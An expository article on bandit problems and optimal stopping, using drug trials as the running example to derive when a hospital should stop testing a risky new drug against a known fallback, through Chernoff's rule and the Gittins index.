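# Continuing to Test a Risky Option When a Safe Fallback Is Available

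## The decision and the terms needed to follow it

Suppose a hospital treats a disease with a standard drug that cures a known share of patients. A new drug may cure many more of them, or it may do almost nothing, and the doctors can find out only by giving it to patients. If the first twenty patients show no benefit, the doctors could go back to the standard drug, or they could put the result down to bad luck and treat another twenty. They have to decide how much bad evidence should end the trial.

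Statisticians and economists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. William R. Thompson set out the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, and medicine is still the standard illustration. The statistician Donald Berry (2025) explains in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* that the doctor has two aims that often conflict: to "earn", by treating the present patient as well as possible, and to "learn", by finding out what will help later patients.

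The standard drug is the fallback, or safe option, which the hospital can use instead of the new drug. "Safe" means that doctors know the drug's value, so even a harsh chemotherapy can be a safe option. They usually know this value from past records, and in many early trials nobody receives the standard treatment. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* describes the usual practice, in which researchers compare the new drug's response rate with a fixed target that represents standard care. The new drug is the risky option because nobody knows at the start whether it is good or bad.

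### The running example

The theory that follows uses one set of numbers throughout, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The model comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005).

The fallback pays 1 per period. The risky option is either good or bad. A bad one never pays anything, while a good one pays 5 at random moments, called breakthroughs, and nothing the rest of the time. Breakthroughs occur at an average rate of 0.4 per period, or one every two and a half periods, so a good risky option pays an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 per period, twice as much as the fallback.

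Keller and colleagues apply the model to an established drug and a new one, and assume that a bad new drug never works, so the first success proves the new drug good. This is a strong assumption, since some patients recover on useless drugs. Keller and Rady (2010) relax it in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, where a bad option also succeeds sometimes, but less often than a good one, so a success raises the hospital's confidence without making it certain. The simpler version is enough for most of what follows.

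The hospital's belief is the probability, given everything it has seen so far, that the risky option is good. Bayes' rule tells the hospital how to revise it. Say the belief starts at 0.5 and one period goes by with no breakthrough. A bad option always gives an empty period. A good one gives an empty period with probability e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. Now picture 1,000 hospitals in this position, 500 with a good drug and 500 with a bad one. After one period about 335 of the first 500 are still waiting for a breakthrough, and so are all 500 of the others. Of the 835 hospitals with nothing to show, 335 have a good drug, so the belief of each should be 335/835, or about 0.40. Written for any starting belief p, the rule is:

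new belief = p·e^(−0.4) / (1 − p + p·e^(−0.4))

A second empty period lowers the belief to 0.31, and a third lowers it to 0.23. The decline is gradual because an empty period is weak evidence, since even a good option has empty periods two times in three. A breakthrough at any point raises the belief to 1. If the hospital goes back to the standard drug, the belief does not change, because doctors learn nothing about the new drug from patients on the standard one.

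*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator (FDA), covers using Bayesian reasoning of this kind to support a trial's main conclusions about safety and effectiveness.

### Later payoffs, and whose payoffs count

Any sacrifice from testing comes now, while the benefit of knowing more comes later. To compare the two, the hospital discounts later payoffs at a fixed rate, which is 0.1 per period in the running example. A payoff one period away then counts for about 90% of the same payoff today, and an income of 1 per period for ever is worth 1/0.1 = 10. A decision-maker might discount out of impatience, or because a third drug could soon displace both of these. Either way, a higher rate favours the fallback. *Bandit problems with Levy payoff processes* (2009) shows that, for a broad class of models, the belief at which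 testing should end rises with the discount rate.

Berry weighs the future by the number of later patients, whereas economists discount later periods. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, and he accepts that a randomised trial with hundreds or even thousands of patients might be roughly the right plan for it. Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 newborns a year, so he would give a new therapy to whichever patients are available until the death rate shows that it is no better than standard care.

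This advice rests on a contested view about whose payoffs count. Berry holds that treating a patient well inside a trial matters as much as treating well one who falls ill after it. The Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics that he wants revised, separates medical practice, which treats patients, from research, which tests hypotheses. Conventional trial designers aim to test hypotheses, and they fix in advance the chance of declaring a useless drug effective. Berry says he failed for years to persuade them. Bandit models incorporate his view because they count every payoff during the test, discounted only for time. Someone who thinks a trial exists to produce knowledge for others will not accept the thresholds from these models without some adjustment.

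### Why the break-even belief is the wrong place to stop

Suppose first that the hospital considers only its current payoff and ignores the value of learning. At belief p, the risky option yields 2p per period on average and the fallback yields 1. The two are equal at p = 0.5, the break-even belief. In general, the break-even belief is the fallback's payoff divided by the payoff of a good risky option. Below it, the hospital gives up some current payoff on average by testing. At a belief of 0.4, for example, the risky option yields 0.8 on average, so the hospital gives up an average of 0.2 in each period of testing.

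It can still be right to accept that loss. Berry gives an example with four patients and two treatments, neither of which is a known fallback. At the start, every success rate is equally likely for each treatment. The first treatment succeeds with patient one and fails with patient two. Its expected success rate is now 1/2, the same as the untried treatment's, so a doctor who considered only patient three could choose either. But the untried treatment is the better choice, because the doctor will learn more from its result about what to give patient four. Over the four patients, the best plan has an expected success rate of 5/9, against 1/2 for any plan that ignores earlier results. With 100 patients, the best plan's expected rate is 0.649, close to the maximum of 2/3 that a doctor could expect by knowing both success rates from the start.

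The gain from testing comes from being able to act on the result. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later, with more information. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) point out in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* that option value is why a lone decision-maker should use the risky option even at beliefs slightly below break-even, where the loss per period is still small.

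The stopping threshold is the belief below which a decision-maker who is already testing should give up. In the running example, it is about 0.167, a third of the break-even belief.

Some trials write a stopping threshold into their plans. VIETNARMS, a trial of hepatitis C treatments in Vietnam, gives some groups a shortened course. According to *The design and statistical aspects of VIETNARMS*, recruitment to such a group stops once the probability that its true cure rate is below 90% exceeds 0.95. In other words, the investigators give up on a short course when the probability that it is good enough falls below 0.05. They do not apply this rule to their fallback, the standard 12-week course, because they already know it cures more than 90% of patients. Trial designers can simply pick a threshold like 0.05, whereas bandit theory tries to derive it from the payoffs.

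The starting threshold is the belief above which a decision-maker who is using the fallback should begin to test the risky option. It can differ from the stopping threshold only if switching between the options has a cost. If switching is free, the two thresholds are the same number, and the hospital uses the new drug above it and the standard drug below it.

Hospitals use something like a starting threshold when deciding whether a drug deserves a larger and more expensive trial. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that screens new drugs, requires at least an 85% predicted chance of success in a later, phase 3 trial. *Ganitumab and metformin plus standard neoadjuvant therapy in stage 2/3 breast cancer* (Yee, Isaacs and colleagues, 2021) reports on a combination that missed this threshold. In one tumour type, an estimated 32% of patients on the combination had no invasive cancer left at surgery,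 against 21% on standard chemotherapy. The investigators put the probability that the combination was better at 91%, but its chance of success in a phase 3 trial at only 51%, so it went no further. Anyone using a threshold needs to know which probability it applies to, because comparing the 91% with the 85% would wrongly suggest that the combination had passed.

### A valuable fallback and the freedom to return to it

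Being free to return to a fallback strengthens the case for experimenting, but a better fallback weakens it. If a new drug fails, patients can go back to the old one, but the better the old drug is, the more they stand to lose while trying the new one. These two effects are easy to confuse, which can make a good fallback seem like a reason to experiment more.

The table compares three plans for the hospital in the running example, at a belief of 0.4. The hospital can stay with the fallback permanently, or commit permanently to the risky option. Or it can test the risky option for one period, keep it if there is a breakthrough, and otherwise return to the fallback permanently. The table gives each plan's total discounted value, first with a fallback that yields 1 per period and then with one that yields 1.6.

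| Plan, at a belief of 0.4 | Fallback pays 1 | Fallback pays 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback for ever | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Risky option for ever, no return | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Risky option for one period, with return unless there is a breakthrough | 11.0 | 15.7 |

The 11.0 is the hospital's earnings during the test plus the expected value of the option it holds afterwards, both discounted. During the test the hospital earns 0.8 on average, or 0.76 after discounting. The chance of a breakthrough is 0.4 × 0.33, or about 0.13. If a breakthrough comes, the hospital keeps an option worth 20; if not, it goes back to one worth 10. The expected value is about 11.3, or 10.24 after one period's discounting, and 0.76 + 10.24 = 11.0.

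When the fallback yields 1, whether a hospital should try the new drug depends on whether it can return to the fallback. With the same drugs and the same belief, it should refuse the new drug if it would have to adopt it permanently, because 8 is less than 10, but should try it if it can return after one period.

When the fallback pays 1.6, the freedom to return is worth even more, raising the value of trying the new drug from 8 to 15.7. The hospital should still not try it, because staying with the old drug is worth 16. With these numbers, no other length of test beats staying either. The excellent old drug limits the loss if the new one fails, but the hospital gets the same benefit from the old drug if it never switches. Testing now sacrifices 0.8 per period on average, up from 0.2, and a good new drug would beat the old one by only 0.4 per period, down from 1.

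Keller and colleagues separate the two effects in their equations. The opportunity cost of testing is the fallback's payoff minus the risky option's expected payoff, so it grows with the value of the fallback. The freedom to return to the fallback adds an option value to what the risky option would be worth to someone permanently committed to it.

### Four questions about any such decision

How pessimistic a decision-maker should become before giving up, and how hopeful before starting, depends on the answers to four questions.

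Trying the risky option sometimes makes it impossible to return to the fallback. A patient can switch back to an old drug but cannot get back an organ that a surgeon has removed.

A hospital that has retrained its staff and let its old supply contract lapse can return to its fallback, but it has to pay to do so. This reversion cost makes the hospital more careful about starting the risky option, and may also make it slower to stop.

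The value of the fallback may also be uncertain. The records on the standard drug may come from healthier patients than the ones now on the ward. If so, the hospital is uncertain how well either drug works for its current patients, and should perhaps be testing both.

Cases differ in whether the decision-maker can learn about the risky option without using it. The hospital in the running example learns nothing more about the new drug once it stops prescribing it. The health authorities that Keller and colleagues describe can learn from trials in other jurisdictions as well as their own, which gives each of them a reason to wait for the others to go first.

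## When to give up on a new option if the old one is known (1956 to 1979)

In the simplest version of the hospital's problem, the doctors know exactly how well the standard drug works, can switch freely between the drugs, and learn about the new drug only by prescribing it. Statisticians call this the one-armed bandit, because only one of the two options has unknown odds.

Two papers analysed the problem in 1956. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, who also introduced the term "two-armed bandit", assumed a fixed number of patients who all count equally. Richard Bellman assumed an endless line of patients, each counting a fixed fraction as much as the one before. Under either assumption, the hospital should do any testing at the start and switch to the standard drug at most once.

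### Why the hospital should switch only once

A hospital treating 100 patients could switch between two drugs in an enormous number of ways, but it can ignore nearly all of these. Suppose the standard drug is the best choice for today's patient, given what the doctors believe about the new one. Giving the standard drug teaches them nothing about the new one, so they will believe the same thing tomorrow. If testing the new drug was not worthwhile today, it will not be worthwhile tomorrow either, when fewer patients remain who could benefit from the result.

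The same point holds for any plan that gives one patient the standard drug and the next patient the new one. If the hospital swapped the order of the two drugs, it would use each as often as before but learn the test result one patient sooner. So the hospital should test the new drug first, and it only has to decide when to stop.

This argument depends on how much weight the hospital gives to later patients. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, allowed a success with patient number m to count for any amount α_m, and they showed that the hospital should never leave the fallback after using it if the sequence of weights is "regular". To check whether a sequence is regular, take the current patient's weight as a share of the total weight of everyone still to be treated, including the current patient:

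α_m / (α_m + α_(m+1) + α_(m+2) + …)

The sequence is regular if this share never falls during the trial. With 100 equally weighted patients, the share is 1/100 for the first patient, 1/99 for the second, and so on up to 1 for the last. With Bellman's endless line of patients, the share is constant. For example, if each patient counts for 90% as much as the one before, the current patient always has 10% of the remaining weight. Berry and Fristedt's result therefore covers both of the 1956 problems.

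A small example shows what goes wrong when the current patient's share of the remaining weight falls. Suppose a new drug either always works or never works, with a 0.4 probability that it works, and the standard drug cures half of all patients. The hospital has six patients and counts the first ten times as heavily as each of the others. Testing the new drug on the first patient sacrifices 0.1 of a cure on average, which counts as 1 after weighting. With probability 0.4 the drug works and each of the other five patients gains half a cure, so the expected benefit is 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 1 and the hospital breaks even. If it waits and tests on the second patient, it sacrifices only 0.1 and expects to gain 0.4 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It should therefore give the first patient the standard drug and test the new one on the second. The current patient's share has by then fallen from 10/15 to 1/5, so learning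 is worth more relative to the sacrifice.

The argument also fails if the hospital can learn while using the fallback. If the standard drug's cure rate is uncertain too, the hospital learns from using either drug and may have good reason to switch back and forth between them. The Gittins index was invented to solve this problem.

The one-armed bandit also fits some decisions unrelated to drug trials. A factory can inspect each item in a batch at a small cost, or ship items unchecked and pay much more for each defective one that reaches a customer. Inspecting is worthwhile if the defect rate is high enough, but the factory learns the defect rate only by inspecting. It should inspect until the defect rate looks low enough, then ship the rest unchecked. Chernoff (1967) shows in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials* that this problem has the same mathematics as the hospital's.

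### Chernoff's rule for a drug trial

The hospital should stop only once, and Chernoff worked out approximately when, for a trial with a large but limited number of patients. This number, called the horizon, or N, includes everyone the hospital expects to treat with either drug, during the test or after it.

Suppose that the standard drug cures a known share p₀ of patients and the new drug cures an unknown share p. If n patients receive the new drug, the expected number of cures is

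N·p₀ + n·(p − p₀)

The hospital cannot affect the first term. It wants n to be as large as possible if the new drug is better and zero if it is worse, but must choose n without knowing which is true. Chernoff replaced the count of cures with a continuous random process, which is a good approximation for a large trial, and assumed that the doctors start with almost no information about p.

He expressed the answer as a "nominal significance level". The hospital calculates the probability that the new drug would have done this badly, or worse, if it were just as good as the standard drug. It should abandon the new drug when this probability falls to the level in the table.

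| Share of the horizon already treated with the new drug | Shortfall needed to stop, in standard deviations | Nominal significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.55 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 2.05 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Suppose 10,000 patients will need treatment for a disease, and the standard drug cures half of those who take it. A hospital testing a new drug should give up on it after 100 patients if it has cured only about 40. The threshold is about 483 cures after 1,000 patients and about 2,480 after 5,000. The hospital should therefore tolerate quite a bad result early in the trial, but halfway through, a shortfall of 20 cures in 5,000 patients is enough reason to give up on the new drug.

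Chernoff warns against reading the nominal level as an ordinary significance level. A conventional trial tests its hypothesis once or a few times at a chosen error rate, but this hospital in effect tests after every patient. Its chance of dropping an equally good drug at some point is therefore far higher than any of the early entries in the table.

Because Chernoff's doctors start with almost no information, the nominal level can be read more naturally as the probability, given the results so far, that the new drug is better than the standard one. If "good" means "better than the standard drug", the last column is the stopping threshold. It starts close to zero because thousands of later patients would benefit if the new drug turned out to be good. It rises to 0.5 by the last patient, who should get whichever drug looks better because nobody will benefit from what the doctors learn.

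A fixed threshold of 0.05, like the one the VIETNARMS investigators chose, would therefore suit only one stage of Chernoff's trial, when the hospital has treated somewhere between 1% and 10% of the horizon. It would end the test too soon before that stage and let the test run too long after it.

### Why the horizon matters so little

This approach requires an estimate of the horizon N, the number of patients who will need a drug before a better one replaces it. Nobody knows this number, and a hospital could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Chernoff argues that even a large error hardly changes the rule, because most of the important quantities depend on N only through its logarithm.

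When the hospital has treated only a small part of the horizon, the threshold is approximately 2n/N. After 100 patients, raising the horizon from 10,000 to a million lowers the threshold from 0.02 to 0.0002. That is a hundredfold change in probability, but the hospital does not need a hundred times as much evidence to get there. In a bell curve, the probability of a result at least a standard deviations below the average shrinks roughly in line with e^(−a²/2). Setting this equal to n/N gives

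a² ≈ 2·ln(N/n)

so the shortfall needed to stop grows more slowly even than the logarithm of the horizon. In this case it goes from 2.05 to 3.55 standard deviations. The hospital that would have given up at 40 cures in 100 now gives up at 32. With a horizon of ten billion, more people than are alive, Chernoff's formula puts the figure at about 23.

He also asks how many failures in a row a hospital should accept if the new drug never works. If the standard drug again cures half of all patients, an equally good drug would fail k times in a row with probability (1/2)^k. A reasonable first guess is to stop when this probability falls to 1/N, which happens after about 13 failures if N is 10,000 and about 20 if N is a million. The bell-curve approximation, which is poor for such extreme results, gives about 18 and 28. Chernoff expects the right answer to lie between the two estimates. Under either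 estimate, a hospital with a hundred times as many future patients should accept at most about ten more failures.

The number of patients still matters, even though it enters the rule through a logarithm. If only 100 patients will ever need treatment, the hospital should drop the new drug after 25 patients if it has cured only about 10 of them. With 10,000 patients to come, it should drop the drug at that point only if it has cured as few as 6. This agrees with Berry's view that a rare disease like Tay–Sachs calls for much less testing than coronary artery disease. But a hospital need not worry about whether its horizon is one million or two million patients.

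Chernoff acknowledges that the model leaves out the cost of giving the new drug and has no control group, so the doctors have to trust that past patients on the standard drug resemble the present ones. If they doubt this, they can treat patients in pairs, one with each drug. The same rule then applies to pairs, with N/2 in place of N, which changes little because of the logarithm. He adds that the two groups need not be equal in size, and that giving one patient the standard drug for every two or three on the new one may be more efficient and easier to defend ethically.

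### Deriving the stopping threshold

In Chernoff's trial, the threshold rises because the supply of patients runs out. The hospital in the running example never runs out of patients, and it discounts the future at a constant rate. It therefore has the same future ahead of it on every day of the test, so its stopping threshold stays constant.

To find that number, let s be the fallback's payoff per period, g the average payoff of a good risky option, λ the rate at which a good option produces breakthroughs, and r the discount rate. In the running example, these are 1, 2, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the hospital's belief has fallen to p and it is considering one last test, lasting a small fraction dt of a period. If the test produces no breakthrough, the hospital will return to the fallback for good.

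The test has a cost. The hospital gives up s and receives g·p on average, so it loses

(s − g·p)·dt

The test may also produce a breakthrough, with probability λ·p·dt. The hospital would then earn g per period for ever instead of s, and the difference is worth (g − s)/r today. The expected gain is

λ·p·dt·(g − s)/r

At the stopping threshold the cost and the gain are equal. Klein and Rady (2010), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, state the condition in this form:

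s − g·p = λ·p·(g − s)/r

Multiplying both sides by r and collecting the terms in p gives r·s = p·(r·g + λ·(g − s)), and so

p* = r·s / (r·g + λ·(g − s))

In the running example, p* = 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.167. At that belief, the risky option yields an average of 0.33 per period, which is 0.67 less than the safe option. Breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of 0.4 × 0.167 = 0.067 per period, and each is worth 10, so the expected gain from testing is also 0.67 per period.

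It is enough for the hospital to consider one more moment of testing, even though it could plan a longer test. A longer test is a series of short ones, and each moment without a breakthrough lowers the belief. Once the belief is below p*, the hospital gives up more in each further moment than in the one before, and is less likely to see a breakthrough. If testing for the next moment is not worthwhile, later moments cannot make a longer test worthwhile.

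Keller and colleagues reach the same threshold by a longer route, which also gives the value of testing at every belief. They write u(p) for the hospital's value per period at belief p and start from the equation

u(p) = s + max{0, b(p) − c(p)}

Here c(p) = s − g·p is the current cost of testing, and b(p) is the benefit of what the hospital learns:

b(p) = λ·p·[g − u(p) − (1 − p)·u′(p)] / r

The term with the slope u′(p) subtracts the value the hospital loses when a moment passes with no breakthrough and its belief drops slightly. This term is zero at the stopping threshold. The hospital is about to return to the fallback, whose value does not depend on the belief, so the value curve must meet the horizontal line at s without a kink. Substituting u(p) = s and u′(p) = 0 into b(p) = c(p) gives the condition above. Keller and colleagues write their threshold as μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs), where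 μ = r/λ, and multiplying the top and bottom by λ gives p*.

Above the threshold, their solution for the value per period is

u(p) = g·p + (s − g·p*) · (1 − p)/(1 − p*) · [Ω(p)/Ω(p*)]^(r/λ)

where Ω(p) = (1 − p)/p is the odds against the risky option being good. The first term is what the hospital would get by committing to the new drug for ever. Everything after it is the option value of being able to go back. At a belief of 0.4, these come to 0.80 and 0.36, or about 11.6 in total discounted value. The one-period test in the earlier comparison was worth 11.0, so at that belief the hospital does better to allow itself a longer test, of about three periods.

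### How long the test lasts

The odds also show how long the hospital should wait for a breakthrough. Each period without one multiplies the odds against the new drug by e^λ, or about 1.49. A hospital that starts at a belief of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, and at the threshold of 0.167 the odds are 5 to 1 against. The time needed to get from one to the other is

[ln Ω(p*) − ln Ω(p₀)] / λ = ln 5 / 0.4 ≈ 4.0 periods

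where p₀ now stands for the starting belief. Counting hospitals gives a check on this. Picture 1,000 hospitals that all start at 0.5, of which 500 have a good drug. Within four periods about 400 of those 500 see a breakthrough and keep the drug. The other 100 give up, together with all 500 hospitals that have a bad drug. Of the 600 that give up, 100 are making a mistake, and 100/600 is 0.167.

So a hospital that follows the best possible rule still abandons a good drug one time in five, and never learns that the drug was good. The threshold balances the risk of this error against the risk of testing a bad drug for too long. Keller and colleagues note that the error is less likely when the decision-maker is more patient or the good option's payoff is higher.

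The next table changes one assumption at a time, always starting from a belief of 0.5.

| Assumption | Stopping threshold | Periods of testing without a breakthrough | Chance of abandoning a good drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.167 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Fallback pays 1.5 instead of 1 | 0.375 | 1.3 | 60% |
| Discount rate is 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 33% |
| Breakthroughs come twice as often and pay half as much | 0.10 | 2.7 | 11% |

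A better fallback has the largest effect because s enters the formula through both the loss from testing and the gain from a breakthrough. With a fallback worth 1.5, the hospital should still test for a little over one period, even though its belief of 0.5 is well below the new break-even belief of 0.75. With a fallback worth 1.6, the threshold rises to 0.44, so the hospital with a belief of 0.4 did best to stay with its old drug.

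The last row shows that a lower threshold need not mean a longer test. When a good drug would produce breakthroughs more often, each period without one is stronger evidence against the drug being tested. The hospital should therefore become more pessimistic before giving up, but it reaches that point sooner.

The formula can also account for an ethical objection that Chernoff raises. He thinks a reasonable trial can hardly avoid sometimes giving patients a treatment that currently looks inferior, and he suggests adding a penalty, real or imaginary, proportional to how inferior it looks. If the penalty equals the expected loss, the left-hand side of the condition for p* doubles. The threshold in the running example then rises from 0.167 to 0.25, exactly as if the discount rate had doubled. A hospital more concerned about giving such treatments can choose a larger penalty, and the threshold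 approaches the break-even belief of 0.5 as the penalty grows. Chernoff does not say how large the penalty should be, and says he does not know the field well enough to discuss the ethics properly.

For most kinds of evidence other than breakthroughs that settle the question at once, nobody has such a simple formula. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, prove a weaker result that holds for any kind of evidence. They measure experimentation by the current payoff that a decision-maker gives up to learn. If rewards are bounded, the expected total under an optimal plan cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst expected rewards, multiplied by δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A decision-maker can always ignore future evidence and stick with whatever looks best now, so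 any current sacrifice must raise expected later payoffs by enough to compensate. Those payoffs have a ceiling, which limits the total sacrifice.

For the running example, this limit is about 10 units of payoff, as much as the fallback would earn if used for ever. The hospital gives up only about 1 unit on average, so the limit is far too loose to serve as a stopping rule here, although Rosenberg and colleagues construct other problems in which the optimal plan gives up almost as much as the limit allows. The limit still implies that an optimal decision-maker cannot keep making sizeable sacrifices for ever, whatever form the evidence takes.

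### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people behave this way when they play alone and can't see anyone else's results. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) review these experiments in *Bandits in the lab* before turning to their own study of groups. Participants respond to the value of information, but they mostly explore too little.

The most favourable evidence comes from Banks, Olson and Porter (1997). Their subjects chose between an option with a known expected payoff and an unknown one, and each choice either won or lost. The best plan began with the unknown option in one version of the game but not in another. Subjects experimented more in the first version, which Hoelzemann and Klein take as a sign that people value what they learn from a costly test. But subjects could experiment more when they should and still stop too soon.

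Later experiments suggest that they do. Hudja and Woods (2020) tested the single-person version of Keller and colleagues' model, used in the running example, and found that subjects tended to explore less than the theory predicts. Anderson (2001, 2012) used other kinds of payoff, including simulated dice rolls and rewards drawn from a bell curve, and also found too little experimentation. His subjects were still willing to pay more than they should have for perfect information about the options.

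That combination is hard to explain if people simply do not care about learning. Anderson attributes it to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds, which would lead someone to avoid the unknown option and also to pay extra to remove the uncertainty. In the bandit models, by contrast, a belief of 0.5 counts the same whether it comes from long experience or from a guess.

Ambiguity aversion explains Hudja and Woods's result less well, because the decision-maker in Keller and colleagues' model knows the starting odds. Ordinary risk aversion could be part of the explanation. The thresholds are for someone who cares only about the average payoff, but a risk-averse person would also care that the risky option pays 5 at unpredictable moments while the fallback pays a steady 1.

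Short-sightedness is another possibility. In an experiment by Meyer and Shi (1995), subjects revised their beliefs broadly in line with Bayes' rule, but they were strongly biased towards the choice with the better immediate payoff and gave too little weight to the later use of the evidence. In the running example, a completely short-sighted hospital stops at the break-even belief. If it starts at a belief of 0.7, it gives up after about two periods without a breakthrough, whereas the best plan is to wait about six.

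People may also be following rules of thumb. Meyer and Shi's subjects came closest to a rule of staying with an option that had just won. Gans, Knox and Croson (2007) found that the optimal plan explained their subjects' choices poorly, and that a rule of switching after a fixed number of failures in a row explained them best. How bad this switching rule is depends on the problem. In the running example it has the right form, because the hospital should give up after a fixed time without a breakthrough, and the only possible mistake is choosing the wrong time. In Chernoff's trial it can be badly wrong, because a drug that has cured 80 of its first 100 patients should not be dropped after a run of failures that would justify dropping an untested drug.

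A moderate error in the length of a test lowers the total value only slightly. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the best plan in the running example has a total value of 12.7, compared with 10 for never testing. A hospital that gives up after two periods instead of four still gets 12.3, and one that waits eight periods gets 12.2. Laboratory subjects who stop somewhat early may therefore lose too little money to notice their mistake. But stopping after two periods has a much larger effect on the new drug's prospects, raising the chance of abandoning a good drug from 20% to 45%.

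## When the fallback's value is also unknown (from 1972)

Suppose the hospital has few records on its standard drug, so it is unsure about both drugs. The rule of switching only once no longer holds, because a hospital that goes back to the standard drug may find it worse than expected, and may then do well to try the new drug again.

In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, Berry (1972) analysed this problem for a fixed number of patients. Each drug has its own unknown cure rate, results from one drug give no information about the other, and the hospital wants as many cures as possible. Berry proved that the hospital should "stay on a winner": if a drug is the best choice for one patient and cures that patient, it is also the best choice for the next. There is no matching rule to switch after a failure, because a drug can fail once and still be the best choice.

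Berry also conjectured which drug the hospital should try first when both look equally good. *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011) gives the exact statement. Suppose that what the doctors know about each drug amounts to having seen u cures and v failures. If u/v is the same for both drugs, the hospital should start with the one that has fewer observations. Berry's four-patient example, in which the untried treatment was the better choice for patient three, fits this pattern. The conjecture was still unproved after almost forty years, though it sounds obvious. The drug with fewer observations is usually the new one, but if the conjecture is right, the hospital should start with the standard drug when the two look equally good and it knows less about the standard one.

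Choosing between two unknown drugs is difficult because the best choice depends on both records at once. With five drugs and 100 possible records for each, the hospital would have to plan for ten billion combinations.

### The Gittins index

In 1974 Gittins and Jones showed that a hospital with an endless line of patients and a constant discount rate can assess each drug separately. In the five-drug case, the hospital needs only 500 numbers, one for each possible record of each drug. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) calls the result a landmark for this reason. Few people had expected the result. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat a story in which someone asks an eminent colleague what he would say if told that the problem had been solved. He replies that it is not the kind of problem that can be solved.

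The method compares each uncertain option with a sure payoff. Suppose the hospital can stop using a drug at any time and receive a fixed payoff every period from then on. It should take a high payoff at once, but test the drug for a while first if the payoff is low. The drug's Gittins index is the payoff at which taking it at once and testing first are equally good. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) calls the index "the equitable surrender value". The hospital should always use the drug with the highest index, and update that drug's index as results come in. A fallback of known value has an index equal to its payoff.

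For the risky option in the running example, the index comes straight from the formula for the stopping threshold p*. Fix the belief p and solve for the fallback's payoff s instead:

p·(r·g + λ·(g − s)) = r·s

index = p·g·(r + λ) / (r + λ·p)

At a belief of 0.5 this is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, although the risky option's expected payoff is only 1.

| Belief | Expected payoff per period | Gittins index |
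|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.167 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.84 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The second row shows the old stopping threshold, where the new drug is worth as much as a fallback with a payoff of 1. The difference between the last two columns is the value of learning, as a payoff per period. It is zero at a belief of 1, when nothing is left to learn.

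*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of the index as the highest discounted average reward that an option can give if the decision-maker chooses well when to stop using it. At a belief of 0.5, the hospital could test the new drug for a brief moment dt and keep it only if a breakthrough comes. The test yields dt on average. A breakthrough has probability 0.2·dt and leaves the hospital with a drug worth 20, which adds 4·dt, for a total reward of 5·dt. The discounted time spent on the drug is dt for the test, plus 2·dt for the 0.2·dt chance of using it for ever, which counts as 10 periods. Dividing the reward of 5·dt by the total time of 3·dt gives an average of about 1.67. This is well above the expected payoff of 1 because the hospital spends a long time on the drug only if the drug is good.

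The index can also favour an option that looks worse on simpler measures. Scully and Terenin show this with "Pandora's box", a search problem from the economist Martin Weitzman. In their example, a person already has a prize of 10, can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes, and keeps only the best prize. The first box contains 14 or nothing, with equal chance. The second contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. After the fee, opening only the first box would add 1 to the person's expected winnings, while opening only the second would add 0.6.

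Even so, the person should open the second box first. A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. For the second box, the index G satisfies (18 − G)/5 = 1, so G is 13, while the first box has an index of 12. Starting with the second box gives 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with the first. The person cannot lose the fallback prize of 10 by looking, so a box with a small chance of a large prize is more attractive than its average suggests.

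### When to check the fallback

Now suppose the hospital's standard drug yields either 0.6 or 1.4 per period, with equal probability, and using it for one period reveals which. Its average is still 1. If the hospital knew the standard drug yielded 0.6, it should test the new drug until its belief fell to 0.079. If it knew the standard drug yielded 1.4, it should stop at 0.318. The old threshold of 0.167 is wrong in both cases, so the doctors have good reason to check the standard drug before they give up on the new one.

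It may seem that they should check it before doing anything else, since switching is free. Whether they should depends on their belief about the new drug. The index α of the unchecked standard drug solves

10·α = 0.95 + 0.905·(0.5·14 + 0.5·10·α)

The left side is the value of retiring at once on a sure payoff of α. The right side is the value of using the standard drug for one period, then keeping it if it pays 1.4 and retiring on α otherwise. That first period is worth 0.95 on average after discounting. Solving for α gives the standard drug an index of about 1.33, which the new drug matches at a belief of 0.284. The hospital should try the standard drug first if its belief is below 0.284 and the new drug first if it is above.

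A hospital that starts at a belief of 0.5 should therefore test the new drug for about 2.3 periods. If there is no breakthrough by then, it should use the standard drug for one period. If that drug yields 1.4, the hospital should keep using it permanently. If it yields only 0.6, the hospital should return to the new drug for up to 3.8 more periods, and settle for the standard drug only when its belief falls to 0.079. It may switch three times, whereas a hospital with a known fallback would switch at most once.

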